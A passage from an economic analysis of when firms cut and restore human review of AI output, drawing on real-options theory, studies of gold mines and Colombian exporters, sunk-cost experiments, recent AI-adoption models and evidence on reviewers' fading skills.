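A rival can hasten the first cut without making sunk costs themselves a reason to hurry. To separate the two effects, we have to compare the example with a case in which switching is free. A firm that can dismiss and rehire reviewers at no cost doesn't need to act before its rival, since it can match the rival whenever that is profitable. It removes review when the saving exceeds the running cost of 1.

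| Switching costs | Firm without a rival | First of two, new customers | First of two, rival's customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None in either direction | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Build cost 4, no way back | 1.71 | 1.17 | 0.77 |
| Build cost 8, no way back | 1.87 | 1.28 | 0.84 |

In the last column, firms that can never restore review make the first cut sooner than firms that can switch freely. An irreversible cut is valuable there because it shows the rival that the leader will not retreat. The rival also has to pay for its own pipeline before it can win customers back. The result holds when there are few competitors, the lead lasts, and the firm left behind loses customers. If the firm left behind does not lose customers, rivalry removes most of the value of waiting, but the threshold stays above 1.

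A higher build cost raises the threshold in every column, because both firms have to pay it. Only being unable to restore review can make them remove it sooner, because the first firm's lead is then permanent. The table covers only the two extremes, and a restoration cost that is high but affordable would fall somewhere between them. A firm should ask whether its customers would leave if a competitor removed review first, and whether they would return once it removed review too. If they would stay, or come back quickly, it can keep its reviewers while it learns how often its AI system fails.

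## 1985 to 2014: tests on mines, exporters and laboratory subjects

The cut and restoration thresholds describe a firm that knows its costs and calculates correctly. It is difficult to test whether real managers behave this way, because researchers cannot observe the thresholds. They see only that a mine was open one year and shut the next, or that a factory exported and then stopped, and have to infer the hysteresis band from how long each state lasts.

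### Gold mines that stay shut

Moel and Tufano (1999), in *When are real options exercised?*, tested Brennan and Schwartz's mine model on 285 North American gold mines between 1988 and 1997. A *real option* is the opportunity to make or reverse an investment, in this case to shut a mine or reopen it. They searched news reports, trade journals and company accounts for the date of each closure and the owner's stated reason. At least once during the period, 213 of the mines closed, for reasons that included exhausted ore, floods and strikes. Owners blamed the gold price for 86 closings, and only 10 mines reopened for economic reasons.

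Gold fell from about $470 an ounce in 1988 to $330 in 1993, and the share of mines shut for economic reasons rose from 4% to 16%. The price then recovered through late 1995, but few mines reopened. When the price fell again, the share rose to about 20% by the end of 1997.

Moel and Tufano estimated how a mine's chance of being open depends on the gold price, its volatility, the mine's costs, and whether the mine was open the year before. An otherwise average mine had a 91.5% chance of being open if it had been open the previous year, and a 16.0% chance if it had been closed. If the past did not matter, the two figures would be the same. If conditions stayed average every year, a closed mine would stay shut for about six years.

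Volatility provides a sharper test, because a manager who recalculates the mine's present value every year, and closes it when the result is negative, has no reason to care how much the price fluctuates. Under the theory, more volatility should make owners slower both to close and to reopen. An increase of one standard deviation in volatility raised an open mine's chance of staying open from 91.5% to 94.0%, a small effect in the predicted direction. For closed mines the estimate also had the predicted sign, but it could easily have been due to chance. Moel and Tufano then fitted the model to data up to 1996 and tested it on 1997. It correctly predicted 78% of the changes from open to closed or back, and versions without volatility did substantially worse.

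The study is weaker on switching costs, which the theory says cause the persistence. Moel and Tufano had no direct figures for the cost of closing or reopening a mine. As substitutes they used the cost of building the mine and whether it was underground, and neither had a detectable effect. They also had too few reopenings to learn much about what leads a mine to reopen, and in most of their estimates the gold price had no significant effect on reopening. Some mines recorded as closed may have been abandoned, since American owners apparently have to clean up a site if they admit to abandoning it. Removing 46 suspect mines left the main results unchanged.

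Moel and Tufano also found that a mine's chance of staying open depended on its owner's other mines, which the mine model leaves out. In one of their estimates, a mine that had been open the year before had a 65.0% chance of staying open if its owner had several mines, but 37.3% if it was the owner's only one. Mines also stayed open more often when the owner's other mines had low costs. It made no difference whether those other mines were in the same state, so shared facilities probably do not explain the pattern. Moel and Tufano suspect that the cause is how firms divide money among their projects. Managers dislike laying people off, and a profitable company can hide a losing mine. The article's final version (2002) still concludes that the theory describes the mines usefully and that these company-level factors also matter.

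For human review, a dislike of layoffs would have the opposite effect, because the layoffs happen when review is first cut. But profits elsewhere could let a firm keep a loss-making pipeline running for longer than the pipeline's own accounts would justify.

Two other studies of natural resources support the theory's account of waiting before an irreversible commitment. *Testing the Option Value Theory of Irreversible Investment* calculated the prices at which Canadian copper mines should have added capacity, and found that the mines' decisions were compatible with them. Ryan Kellogg's 2014 study of oil drilling in Texas took expected volatility from the prices of options on oil futures, which reflect traders' expectations. When expected volatility rose, companies drilled less, by about as much as the theory recommends. Both studies are relevant to the initial decision to cut human review,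 but not to the decision to restore it, because the investments they examined could not be reversed.

### Sunk costs or lasting differences

The gap between 91.5% and 16.0% does not prove that switching costs keep mines open or shut, because mines differ, and a good mine will be open in most years whatever its owner did last year. Moel and Tufano allowed for this in some estimates by giving each mine its own term in the equation, but those terms are imprecise because there are at most ten years of data per mine.

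In a made-up example, half of a group of factories make products that foreigners like, and each of them exports in nine years out of ten. Each of the others exports in one year out of ten. Starting to export costs nothing, and no factory's decision depends on what it did the year before. Of the factories that exported last year, 90% make the products that foreigners like, so 82% will export again this year. Of the factories that did not export last year, 18% will export this year. The gap of 64 percentage points comes entirely from differences between the two kinds of factory, with no hysteresis.

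The two explanations imply different outcomes if a law forces every firm to use human review for two years and then lapses. If firms had worked without review because their tasks suited it, they would drop review again. If sunk costs had kept them from bringing review back, many would keep their reviewers, because they would have to pay again to remove them.

The order of events helps to separate the explanations. Suppose a factory exports in two years out of four and has the same chance of exporting every year. The two export years can fall in six equally likely orders, and in three of them they are adjacent. If starting to export costs money, a factory will avoid starting twice, so the two years should be adjacent in more than half of such cases. Econometricians call this *true state dependence*, meaning that last year's state itself affects this year's decision.

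But temporary luck can also lead a factory to export for several years in a row. A factory that wins a large foreign customer may export for three years and stop when the customer leaves, even if it faced no sunk cost. To rule this out, a researcher has to know how profitable exporting was for each factory in each year.

### Colombian exporters

Colombia's manufacturing exports boomed in the 1980s as its currency lost value, and many plants entered or left foreign markets. In *The Decision to Export in Colombia*, Roberts and Tybout (1997) estimated a model that allows for sunk costs. They found that, after accounting for differences in profitability, having exported before raised a plant's probability of exporting by as much as 60 percentage points.

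This advantage did not last long. *An empirical model of sunk costs and the decision to export*, an earlier version that used data from 1981 to 1989, reports that a plant that had been out of the market for a year could return for substantially less than a first-time exporter. After a longer absence, the cost of returning was not significantly different from the cost of a first entry. The entry cost had paid for packaging, better quality, marketing channels and knowledge of foreign demand, and this evidence suggests that most of their value disappeared within about two years.

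A firm that has restored human review and stopped using its AI pipeline is like a lapsed exporter. The pipeline may lose its value as the software around it changes and the people who understood it leave. If this happens as quickly as a lapsed exporter loses the value of its entry investment, the firm will soon have to pay the full build cost to cut review again, as Dixit's model assumes.

Das, Roberts and Tybout (2006), in *Market Entry Costs, Producer Heterogeneity, and Export Dynamics*, estimated the cost of entering export markets. They studied 136 plants in leather products, basic chemicals and knitted fabrics that operated continuously from 1981 to 1991. The data included each plant's export sales and total costs but not its profit from exporting, so the researchers had to work it out.

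A firm that sets its price to maximise profit keeps a share of its revenue equal to one divided by the *elasticity of demand*, which measures how strongly sales fall when the price rises. Das and colleagues estimated each plant's elasticity largely from its ratio of costs to sales. The averages were between 12.7 and 14.2, so plants kept about 7% of their export revenue as profit before fixed costs.

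Das and colleagues then used yearly changes in plants' export sales to estimate how long good and bad luck lasted. This let them estimate the profit every plant could expect from exporting, including plants that were not exporting. They could therefore compare plants with similar prospects that had and had not exported the year before. If those that had exported did so again much more often than the others started, the cost of entry explained the difference in their model.

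The average entry cost was between $412,000 and $430,000 for small plants and between $344,000 and $402,000 for large ones. At a margin of 7%, a plant would need $5.7 million of foreign sales to recover $400,000. Plants that entered paid considerably less than the average, because the cost varies and plants tend to enter when it is low.

The estimates imply a wide band. In 1991, the probability that a plant that had exported the year before would continue was above 0.9 for leather producers and above 0.8 for knitting mills. The probability that a plant outside the export market would enter was generally below 0.2 in knitting and chemicals. For many plants, the probability of staying in the market was as much as 0.7 higher than the probability of entering it. For most plants, the largest part of the value of exporting was the option to export again the next year without paying to enter, and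 this option mattered most for the knitting mills.

Das and colleagues used the model to simulate a lasting 20% fall in the value of the peso. Over ten years, the number of exporting knitting mills rose by 37%, but chemical exporters rose by only 4%, because few chemical plants were close to their threshold. The increase in exporting mills was 18% if their managers wrongly believed that the old exchange-rate pattern still applied. This supports the view that a shock moves firms across the band only to the extent that they expect it to last.

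Volatility mattered much less than in Dixit's examples. Doubling the variance of exchange-rate shocks raised the number of exporting mills by only 3% after five years, and Das and colleagues explain the increase by the shape of the profit function, not by a wider band. In chemicals, the doubling had no effect on exports. O'Brien and Folta note that an earlier study of exporters, by José Campa, gave only mixed support for the option theory, which they attribute to its reliance on exchange rates, only one source of uncertainty. The same objection applies to Das and colleagues' results, since most of a small exporter's uncertainty may concern its own customers.

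The entry-cost estimates depend on how Das and colleagues modelled each plant's luck, as the sum of two components that each fade at a steady rate. If some kinds of good luck last longer than that, the estimated sunk cost will include part of their effect. The sample also leaves out plants that went out of business, for which the cost of a failed attempt to export may have mattered most.

### Decisions in the laboratory

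Laboratory experiments avoid the problem of lasting differences among firms because the experimenter sets the costs and the volatility. In 2009 Ryan Oprea, Daniel Friedman and Steven Anderson published an experiment in which people chose when to pay a fixed cost for an asset whose value moved at random. The best rule is to wait until the value exceeds the cost by a certain margin. When the margin was small, people invested at close to the right value. When it was larger, they invested too early at first but moved toward the right value after many rounds.

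Serkan Sandri, Christian Schade, Oliver Musshoff and Martin Odening studied the opposite decision in 2010. Their subjects, some of them entrepreneurs, held a project whose returns fluctuated and could give it up for a fixed sum. Most held on longer than a simple present-value calculation would justify, so they seemed to understand that waiting has value. But they held on even longer than is optimal under option theory, and the entrepreneurs did no better than the others.

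Managers who make both mistakes will remove review too early and restore it too late. For the firm with a volatility of 40%, the correct thresholds are about 2.0 for removing review and 0.55 for restoring it. If its saving starts at 1.0 and it instead removes review at 1.6 and restores it at 0.4, the chance that it ever removes review rises from 50% to 63%, and the expected time without review rises from 11 to 14 years. These mistaken thresholds are only illustrative, and the two experiments used different people and different tasks.

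The investors improved with practice, but few firms will get any. A company might remove human review from a task once in a decade, under conditions that never recur exactly. A firm with many similar tasks has a better chance to learn, provided someone compares the results.

### Patience or stubbornness

People may have held on too long because they let past spending influence them, a mistake known as the *sunk-cost fallacy*. In their 1985 experiments, Arkes and Blumer asked people to imagine running a company that could spend its last $1 million of research money on a plane that radar could not detect, although a rival was already selling a better one. About 85% would spend the money if the company had already put $9 million into the project, compared with about 17% if the project had not begun. The remaining cost and the prospects were the same in both versions, so option value cannot explain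 the difference.

Another possibility is *escalation of commitment*, in which people put more into a failing course of action because they chose it. In Barry Staw's 1976 experiment, business students divided a company's research money between two divisions. Staw then told some of them that the division they had favoured was doing badly. These students gave it more in the next round than students who saw the same bad results but believed somebody else had made the first choice.

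O'Brien and Folta think that researchers have made too much of such findings. They cite Friedman and colleagues, who in 2007 produced a sunk-cost effect in the laboratory only after considerable effort and found it small and erratic. They also cite an experiment by Biyalogorsky and colleagues in which people persisted because they revised their beliefs too little after bad news, not because they had been personally involved in the original decision. O'Brien and Folta add that managers deciding whether to leave an industry take more time than experimental subjects and have to answer for the result, both of which tend to reduce bias.

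Their own evidence comes from a large sample of business units that public corporations closed or sold. Uncertainty made firms less likely to leave an industry, but only where the sunk costs of entering and leaving were large. Option theory predicts this combination, whereas a manager who merely regrets past spending has no obvious reason to respond to uncertainty.

The result does not settle the matter. O'Brien and Folta measured sunk costs partly by how much an industry relies on technology. A firm in a technology-reliant industry has usually spent a lot on research and would have to spend a lot to re-enter it after leaving, so the measure does not separate past spending from future spending. Uncertainty may also make it easier for a stubborn manager to keep hoping.

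The table shows how each explanation, on its own, would affect the saving at which a firm restores human review. A lower figure means the firm tolerates a worse result before bringing reviewers back.

| What changes, with everything else equal | Option value | Sunk-cost fallacy | Escalation of commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm paid more for the same pipeline | Unchanged | Lower | Unchanged |
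| Bringing reviewers back becomes cheaper | Higher | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| The saving becomes more volatile | Lower | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| A new manager replaces the one who made the cut | Unchanged | Unchanged | Higher |

The first row is hard to observe because a pipeline that was expensive to build is usually expensive to rebuild. Discounts can separate the two costs. Suppose two firms bought the same pipeline, one at full price and the other under an introductory offer that has since ended. Both would now pay the same to rebuild it, so if the firm that paid full price tolerates larger losses before it restores review, the reason is the money it has already spent. Arkes and Blumer ran a similar test with theatre season tickets and found that people who had paid full price went to more plays in the first half of the season than people who had been given a discount.

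The last row is easier to check because companies announce changes of management. But a new manager may also bring new information or new orders, so if reviewers returned soon after such a change, it would suggest escalation without proving it.

### From gold prices to unreviewed errors

The field studies give good reason to expect that a firm without human review will be slow to bring it back. They don't establish how slow, because the width of the band depends on costs and volatility that differ between businesses. They also provide little evidence about the restoration cost, R. The models assume that a Colombian plant can stop exporting at no cost, and the proxies for the cost of closing a mine had no detectable effect.

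A greater obstacle is that the saving from removing review is much harder to observe than the price of gold. Das and colleagues had no figures for export profits but could estimate them from export sales. Outsiders have no comparable data for estimating a firm's losses from unreviewed errors, and the firm itself may discover them late.

A researcher therefore cannot easily tell whether a firm stays without reviewers because restoring them is expensive, because its AI system works well on its tasks, or because it has not noticed its losses. Suppose a firm's saving falls from 1.3 to 0.5, well below its restoration threshold of 0.71, but its managers still believe it is 1.1. They will carry on without reviewers, and from outside the firm will seem to have a very wide band.

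A firm's response to an independent audit might separate these cases. If the audit finds heavy losses and the firm restores review within weeks, the firm had not known about the losses, and sunk costs explain little of the delay. If the firm confirms the losses and still does not restore review, switching costs or stubbornness are more likely explanations.

A firm that still has a person check one in fifty cases at random can estimate its error rate and multiply it by the cost of an error. The result could serve the same purpose as export sales did in the Colombian study. A researcher with these figures could compare firms that have similar tasks and error rates but had different review arrangements the year before. The Colombian study needed eleven years of records from industries where plants entered and left the market in most years. Few firms have yet removed human review and brought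 it back, and the publicised reversals from 2025 and 2026 are too few for such a comparison.

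## 2024 to 2026: models and data on when firms commit to AI

Because few firms have removed human review and brought it back, researchers have mostly studied the earlier decision of whether and when to adopt AI. Several papers from 2024 to 2026 apply the theory of irreversible investment to this decision. The papers give people different roles alongside the AI system, which limits what readers can learn from each about human review.

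### People, AI or both

*Integrating Generative Artificial Intelligence and Humans in Management under Uncertainty* (Liu, 2024) compares four ways for a firm to start serving a market. The firm can employ only people, use only AI, divide the tasks between them, or let AI do everything while people improve its output ("human in the loop"). In the model, demand follows geometric Brownian motion, and the firm waits until demand is high enough to justify the cost of starting.

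In Liu's main example, people earn the firm 10 a year per unit of demand. AI earns 10 if its output is good and 5 if it is poor. The table is based on even odds of good and poor output, a volatility of 20%, a discount rate of 4% and demand growth of 1% a year.

| Arrangement | Yearly profit per unit of demand | One-off cost | Demand at which the firm starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 10.0 | 11.0 | 0.081 |
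| Tasks divided, 84% to AI | 7.9 | 3.2 | 0.030 |
| AI only | 7.5 | 3.0 | 0.029 |
| AI with a human in the loop | 24.6 | 7.0 | 0.021 |

Having a human in the loop more than triples the AI's profit, so this arrangement becomes worthwhile at a lower level of demand than AI alone. Liu's conclusion that relying on AI alone is suboptimal depends on how the model prices human input. Raising the AI's profit by 10% through human input costs 0.0003, while the AI system costs 3, so a little human input is worthwhile at any level of demand. If the same 10% increase cost 1, AI alone would become worthwhile at a demand of 0.029, and AI with a human in the loop only at 0.036. Liu also treats human input as a one-time cost, whereas firms pay reviewers every year.

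Liu finds that human input becomes more valuable as demand becomes more volatile. The best amount of human input raises the AI's profit by 173% at a volatility of 10%, and by 228% at 20%. In this model, human input multiplies good and poor output alike, so it does not reduce risk. In a more volatile market, the firm waits for higher demand before it starts (0.021 instead of 0.012), and the larger market justifies spending more on people. The model leaves out the prevention of rare, expensive errors, which is a different reason for a firm to keep reviewers.

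A firm that uses AI alone can later add people, which is the closest the model comes to restoring review. It adds them when demand has grown enough to repay the cost, whereas the firm in Dixit's model restores review when its saving has shrunk. Higher volatility raises the demand at which the firm adds people and lowers the demand at which it abandons the activity, so the firm, like Dixit's, keeps its current arrangement over a wider range of conditions.

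Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) ask in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* how accurate an AI system a firm should pay for. Each gain in accuracy costs more than the one before, so a firm often does best to buy less accuracy than full automation needs and have people finish the work. The team studied 420 tasks that computer vision could help with, using a survey of 3,778 experts and experiments on the cost of accuracy. They estimate that individual firms would find it worthwhile to automate work that accounts for about 11% of the pay for those tasks, mostly through partial automation. The share rises sharply if one supplier can spread its development costs over the whole economy.

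Li and colleagues consider partial automation a common long-run outcome, not just a stage on the way to full automation. A partially automated firm would keep human review only for difficult cases. Their framework compares costs under current technologies and prices, so it does not account for volatility or option value.

### Deploy, pilot or wait

Tewari's model adds uncertainty about AI itself. The best AI systems on the market have a value of 1 this year and an uncertain, higher value next year. A firm's yearly surplus from AI is that value multiplied by the firm's ability to use AI, which starts at 0.8. Full deployment costs 2. The firm can deploy now, wait a year and then decide, or pay 0.12 for a pilot that earns nothing but raises the firm's ability to 1.2 before it decides.

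A firm that deploys now also learns by doing, which raises its ability to 1.0. But its installed system gains only a share of next year's progress, because improving it further would require new engineering, another supplier or redesigned controls. Suppose the best systems next year have an expected value of 1.8 and the share is 20%. The installed system is then worth an average of 1.16 next year, which is 1.0 plus a fifth of the 0.8 improvement. The firm earns 0.8 now and 1.10 in today's money next year, for a total of 1.90, which is 0.10 less than the cost of 2.

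| Expected value of the best AI next year | Share of progress captured | Deploy now | Pilot | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 20% | −0.10 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| 1.8 | 80% | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| 2.4 | 20% | 0.02 | 0.73 | 0.16 |
| 2.4 | 90% | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.16 |

In the first row, the pilot is valuable because it raises the chance that full deployment will pay next year from 5% to 57%. A firm that learned nothing from its pilot would have lost the 0.12.

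Faster progress can be a reason to delay, because a firm that has not yet committed can get the full value of a better system. If the captured share stays at 20%, raising the expected value of next year's best systems from 1.8 to 2.4 adds 0.11 to the value of deploying now, 0.15 to the value of waiting and 0.61 to the value of piloting. The share that the installed system must capture to make immediate deployment the best choice rises from 48% to 73%. Tewari's general condition is that faster progress favours waiting over deploying if the firm's present ability times the probability that it will deploy later exceeds the captured share times its ability after deploying now. A firm that is unlikely ever to deploy therefore gains little from waiting for better models.

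Greater uncertainty about next year's AI progress raises the value of piloting and waiting, even if average expected progress stays the same, because a firm that has not committed can decline to deploy if progress is disappointing. It does not change the value of deploying now, which depends only on the average.

For human review, the share of later progress that a firm captures depends largely on the controls that replaced the reviewers. If a firm tested its automated checks with only one model, it has to repeat the tests when the supplier offers a better one. A firm that still has reviewers can adopt the new model sooner, because they will catch some of its unfamiliar mistakes. Removing review can therefore lower this share, a drawback of the first cut that the static thresholds leave out.

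A firm that waits also depends on what its supplier discloses. *Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025) applies option theory to AI developers, who choose between cheap, reversible patches and costly major changes and decide how often to publish performance and safety results. The model predicts that developers publish less just before a major change, which would leave their customers with less evidence at that point.

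Tewari says he may hold investments that the topic affects, and he describes his numbers as illustrative. His model also overstates the value of adaptable systems because it leaves out the cost, delay and complexity that he acknowledges adaptability can add. He recommends that a firm name in advance the observable condition that will turn a pilot into full deployment and the one that will end it, and this advice applies directly to review.

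### Automation that outlasts a crisis

In *Optimal automation under overdispersed discrete risk*, Cha, Han and colleagues (2026) study how much a financial firm should automate when its losses come in bursts. They consider automation such as algorithmic clearing of trades and smart contracts (agreements that software carries out when set conditions hold). Automation limits losses but costs money to install and adjust.

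Suppose a firm suffers four losses a month on average. If the losses occur independently at a steady rate, 0.8% of months will have ten or more. If they cluster strongly, with a variance of 20 instead of 4, 10.7% of months will have ten or more. When ten losses together cost more than ten times as much as one, clustering raises the expected cost of the worst months even though the average number of losses is the same, which gives the firm more reason to automate.

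Cha and colleagues then let the firm move between normal and stressful periods. A crisis leads it to automate, and when conditions return to normal, it may not fully reverse the change because adjusting is costly. The mechanism is the same as in Baldwin and Krugman's account of the dollar, with clustered losses in place of the exchange rate.

In their model, automation protects the firm, whereas an AI system without reviewers can cause the losses. Its errors may well cluster, since one flaw in a system that handles every case can spoil many cases at once. A crisis could therefore lead a firm to remove review or to restore it. If cases surged, the firm might remove reviewers who could not keep up, and then not bring them back when the surge ended. If errors surged, it would have a reason to restore review, and the cost of removing review again would then help to keep it in place.

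Cha and colleagues' evidence is daily data on the S&P 500, an index of American share prices. Large price jumps cluster in these data, which supports their premise about risk, but the data cannot show whether any firm automated in a crisis or went back afterwards.

### Staying with AI when switching is free

A task can also stay with AI without any hysteresis. Banerjee and Singh (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, model an organisation that gives each task to a person or an AI agent, whichever is cheaper, counting the expected cost of errors, compliance and lost reputation. They assume that the cost of a more capable AI system grows no faster than the cost of a more skilled person, which they call a premise of the model, not a universal fact. An AI system's training cost is spread over all its tasks. A system that costs $10 million to train costs $1 million per task if it does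 ten tasks and $10,000 if it does a thousand, so more tasks can move to AI even when the system has not improved.

Their result that tasks do not return to people assumes negligible switching costs. Without such costs, the threshold for cutting human review is the same as the threshold for restoring it. A firm then has no reason to keep a more expensive arrangement, so tasks stay with AI only because it remains cheaper.

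The two explanations predict different behavior when the saving falls. Suppose it falls from 1.6 to 0.9. A firm with a running cost of 1 that can switch freely would restore review, but the example firm, whose restoration threshold is 0.71, would not. If the saving rose to 2 instead, neither firm would restore review, so an outsider could not tell them apart. Evidence for hysteresis therefore has to come from firms whose saving has fallen.

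### Which models remove the reviewers

The models also differ in whether human review is the thing that a firm gives up.

| Model | What the firm chooses | What people do | Whether the firm can go back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu | When to start, and with people, AI or both | Do the work or improve the AI's output | It can replace people with AI or add people to AI, but cannot switch away from a human in the loop |
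| Li and colleagues | How accurate an AI system to buy | Finish what the AI leaves undone | The firm chooses once |
| Tewari | Deploy, pilot or wait | Gain experience with AI | No, once it has deployed |
| Cha and colleagues | How much to automate | No separate role | Yes, at a cost |
| Banerjee and Singh | A person or AI for each task | Do the task instead of AI | Yes, almost freely |

Of the five models, Liu's comes nearest, because it treats AI alone and AI with a human in the loop as separate choices. Its firm can also replace an all-human workforce with AI alone. But once the firm has a human in the loop, it cannot switch away, so the model does not include a first move from AI with reviewers to AI without them. Banerjee and Wang's *The Reverse Big Push* fits better, because its firms can, at a cost, dismiss and rebuild the teams that check the AI system's work. But its savings do not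 change randomly, so it cannot produce Dixit's thresholds.

The results on waiting apply fairly well to human review, because removing reviewers, like adopting AI, requires spending that a firm can't recover. The predictions about restoring review still depend on the analogy with Dixit's exporters.

### Whether exposed firms have waited

Tewari reads two studies together as evidence that uncertainty can hold back irreversible investment and make waiting more valuable. Gandhi, Kedia and colleagues (2026), in *Awaiting the Prompt?*, report that firms whose workers were more exposed to generative AI reduced investment after the launch of a widely used AI assistant in late 2022. They attribute this to uncertainty about AI's effects and to the value of being able to wait. Yue and Zhou (2025), in *The Option Value of Waiting*, examine how a firm's market value relates to its AI investment, its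 exposure to uncertainty and its learning.

Exposed firms might have invested less because they expected AI to take their customers, not because they had the option to wait. Share prices are evidence against this explanation. *Equity Prices the Opportunity, Debt Prices the Risk* cites work by Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang, who found that the market value of highly exposed firms rose sharply after ChatGPT's release. Option theory predicts this combination of rising value and falling investment, because an option can be worth a great deal before anyone uses it.

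Another explanation fits both facts. A firm that expects to do the same work with fewer employees may need fewer offices and computers, so its value could rise and its investment fall even if it is not waiting to invest. Later investment could distinguish the two explanations, because firms that were waiting should invest heavily once they know more, while firms that need less equipment should not.

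More recent data show firms with greater exposure to AI spending more. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026) measures exposure by each firm's "AI beta" as of September 2025. In finance, a beta shows how strongly a firm's share price moves with some factor. Over the three quarters that ended between October 2025 and June 2026, capital spending grew roughly 9 to 11 percentage points faster for each additional unit of AI beta. Research spending grew only about 2 points faster in two versions of the estimate, and the difference was not statistically significant in the other two.

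This change from caution to spending resembles the behaviour of Bernanke's investors, who stop building while the cartel's future is unclear and commit once they have learned enough. It is only weak evidence that firms behaved this way, because one study measures exposure through a firm's workers and the other through its share price. Firms with high AI betas may also include those that build data centres and sell AI services, whose spending is not evidence about firms that use AI in their own work. Neither study measures human review. Much of a firm's build cost goes on redesigned processes, testing and severance pay, most of which may not appear in its accounts as capital spending.

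Past investment also affects which firms commit early. *Organizational Technology Ladders* (2026) finds that firms that had treated remote work and other technology as a lasting investment were better placed to adopt generative AI. It measures adoption by how often a firm's job advertisements mention generative AI. The finding fits the shared platform example, in which a firm that has already paid for data connections and controls needs a smaller saving to justify the next cut. The paper also finds that remote work had a larger effect on AI adoption at firms that ordered staff back to the office, and takes this as a sign that remote work had made coordination difficult there. Those firms had more to save by using AI to replace an arrangement that was working badly.

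### Why a firm's threshold lies below society's

A firm that delays AI adoption in its own interest may still commit sooner than is good for everyone else. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy that can replace an old technology, sector by sector, with one that grows faster but may turn out to be harmful. If a disaster reveals the harm, some of the sectors that adopted the new technology cannot switch back. A planner who wants the best outcome for society should adopt gradually, because each year without a disaster makes one less likely, and sectors that have not yet adopted are safe if one happens.

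In their example, output grows by 2% a year with the old technology and 2.6% with the new one. The chance that the new technology is dangerous is 20%, and if it is, the disaster comes after 20 years on average. Half of the sectors using the technology then cannot switch back, and the harm in each is between one and five times its output. If no disaster occurs, the estimated chance of danger falls to about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40. A sector should adopt once this year's gain exceeds this year's expected loss, which is the chance of a disaster this year, times the chance of being unable to switch back, times the loss that this would cause. With these figures, no sector should adopt for about 18 years, and the most dangerous should wait about 40.

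Faster growth makes the full transition slower. If output with the new technology grows by 3.8% a year, the first sector should adopt after about 9 years, but the last should wait almost 60. The harm grows with the power of the technology, so a sector that cannot return to the old technology loses more. Delay also sacrifices less, because most of the benefits lie far in the future. Tewari similarly finds that a firm should wait to buy a better system, whereas Acemoglu and Lensman find that society should wait to learn whether the system is dangerous. In *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, a planner who is unsure how much automation a given amount of computing will yield may also invest more cautiously.

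Firms in Acemoglu and Lensman's model use the same rule as the planner but count only the harm that they bear themselves. If the harm would be four times a sector's output and the firm would bear half of that harm, the planner would wait about 40 years to adopt, but the firm would adopt after 29. Sectors may also adopt in the wrong order, with one that does great harm to others going first. Their example is disinformation on social media, which may be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms.

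The same gap affects both of Dixit's thresholds for human review. Suppose customers and bystanders always bear extra losses equal to a fifth of the firm's yearly saving. With a build cost of 4 and a restoration cost of 2, the firm removes review when its own saving reaches 1.52 and restores it when the saving falls to 0.71. If the firm bore the extra losses too, it would remove review when its saving, before subtracting them, reached 1.90 and restore it at 0.89. A firm that does not pay for all the harm therefore removes review too early and restores it too late.

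Acemoglu and Lensman assume that every firm able to switch back after a disaster does so. They note that, without this assumption, firms that bore too little of the harm would keep using the technology even where they could abandon it.

The proposed remedy is a yearly tax on using the technology before any disaster. The tax is the product of the chance of a disaster, the chance of being unable to go back, and the part of the loss that falls on others. A regulator would need to know that loss for each sector. If it knows only roughly which sectors are the most dangerous, it can bar those from using the technology until a set date and let the rest choose. For human review, a charge equal to the harm that unreviewed errors do to others would correct both thresholds, if someone could measure that harm.

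The case for gradual adoption depends on what society learns in the meantime. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that evidence of danger arrives at the same rate however many sectors use the technology. They acknowledge that early use might teach people how to use it safely, which could justify trying it in a few sectors first. A regulator could apply the same idea to human review by letting a few firms drop it, provided they report their errors and keep enough reviewers to bring it back.

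## 2025 to 2026: fading skills and the price of keeping reviewers ready

A regulator that lets a firm drop human review on condition that it can bring review back is relying on reviewers who can still do the job. In Dixit's model an abandoned investment "rusts" at once, so a firm that returns pays the full build cost again. Lapsed Colombian exporters lost most of the value of their investment within about two years. The model's restoration cost, by contrast, stays the same however long the firm has gone without review, which is unlikely for human review. A firm can call back a team it dismissed last month at very little cost, but after five years it will mostly be recruiting and training new people.

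### A restoration cost that grows

R rises as former reviewers leave or forget the work. The AI system also changes, so even someone who remembers the work has to learn how the current version fails.

Suppose R is $2 million when the illustrative firm makes its first cut, and rises by $1 million for each year without review until it reaches $10 million. The firm's threshold table, with rows added for R at $6 million and $8 million, then gives a restoration threshold for each date.

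| Years without review | Restoration cost (R) | Restoration threshold (S_L) | Yearly loss the firm tolerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| 6 | 8 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| 8 or more | 10 | 0.52 | 0.48 |

A saving of 0.62 would be enough to bring the reviewers back two years after the cut but not four years after it, even though the AI system and its errors are the same at both dates.

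These thresholds assume that each year's R will never rise again. A firm that expects R to rise has a reason to restore review sooner. Suppose a firm loses 0.3 this year by running without review, and from next year will lose either 0.6 a year or nothing, with equal odds. The discount rate is 10%, and the firm will not cut review again once it is restored. Restoring now for 2 avoids expected losses with a present value of 3.3, a gain of 1.3. If the firm waits, it will restore review next year only if the losses turn out to be 0.6 a year. Waiting is worth 2.09 today if R stays at 2, so the firm should wait. If R will be 4 next year, waiting is worth only 1.18, so the firm should restore now. The two choices are worth the same if R will be 3.74 next year.

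Fading skill therefore leads an attentive firm to bring reviewers back sooner and leaves an inattentive firm stuck without them. It should also make the first cut harder to justify, because the firm will probably want its reviewers back only after R has risen. The right threshold for that cut is between 1.52, for an R of 2, and 1.63, for an R of 10.

### How much skill people lose

The most discussed measurement comes from colonoscopy, where AI software marks suspected polyps on the doctor's screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, whose study Zhou (2025) reviews in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, studied nineteen doctors at four Polish centres who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The doctors examined some patients without AI both before and after their centres introduced it. In these examinations, the share of patients found to have at least one adenoma, a growth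 that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before to 22.4% of 648 in the three months after. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

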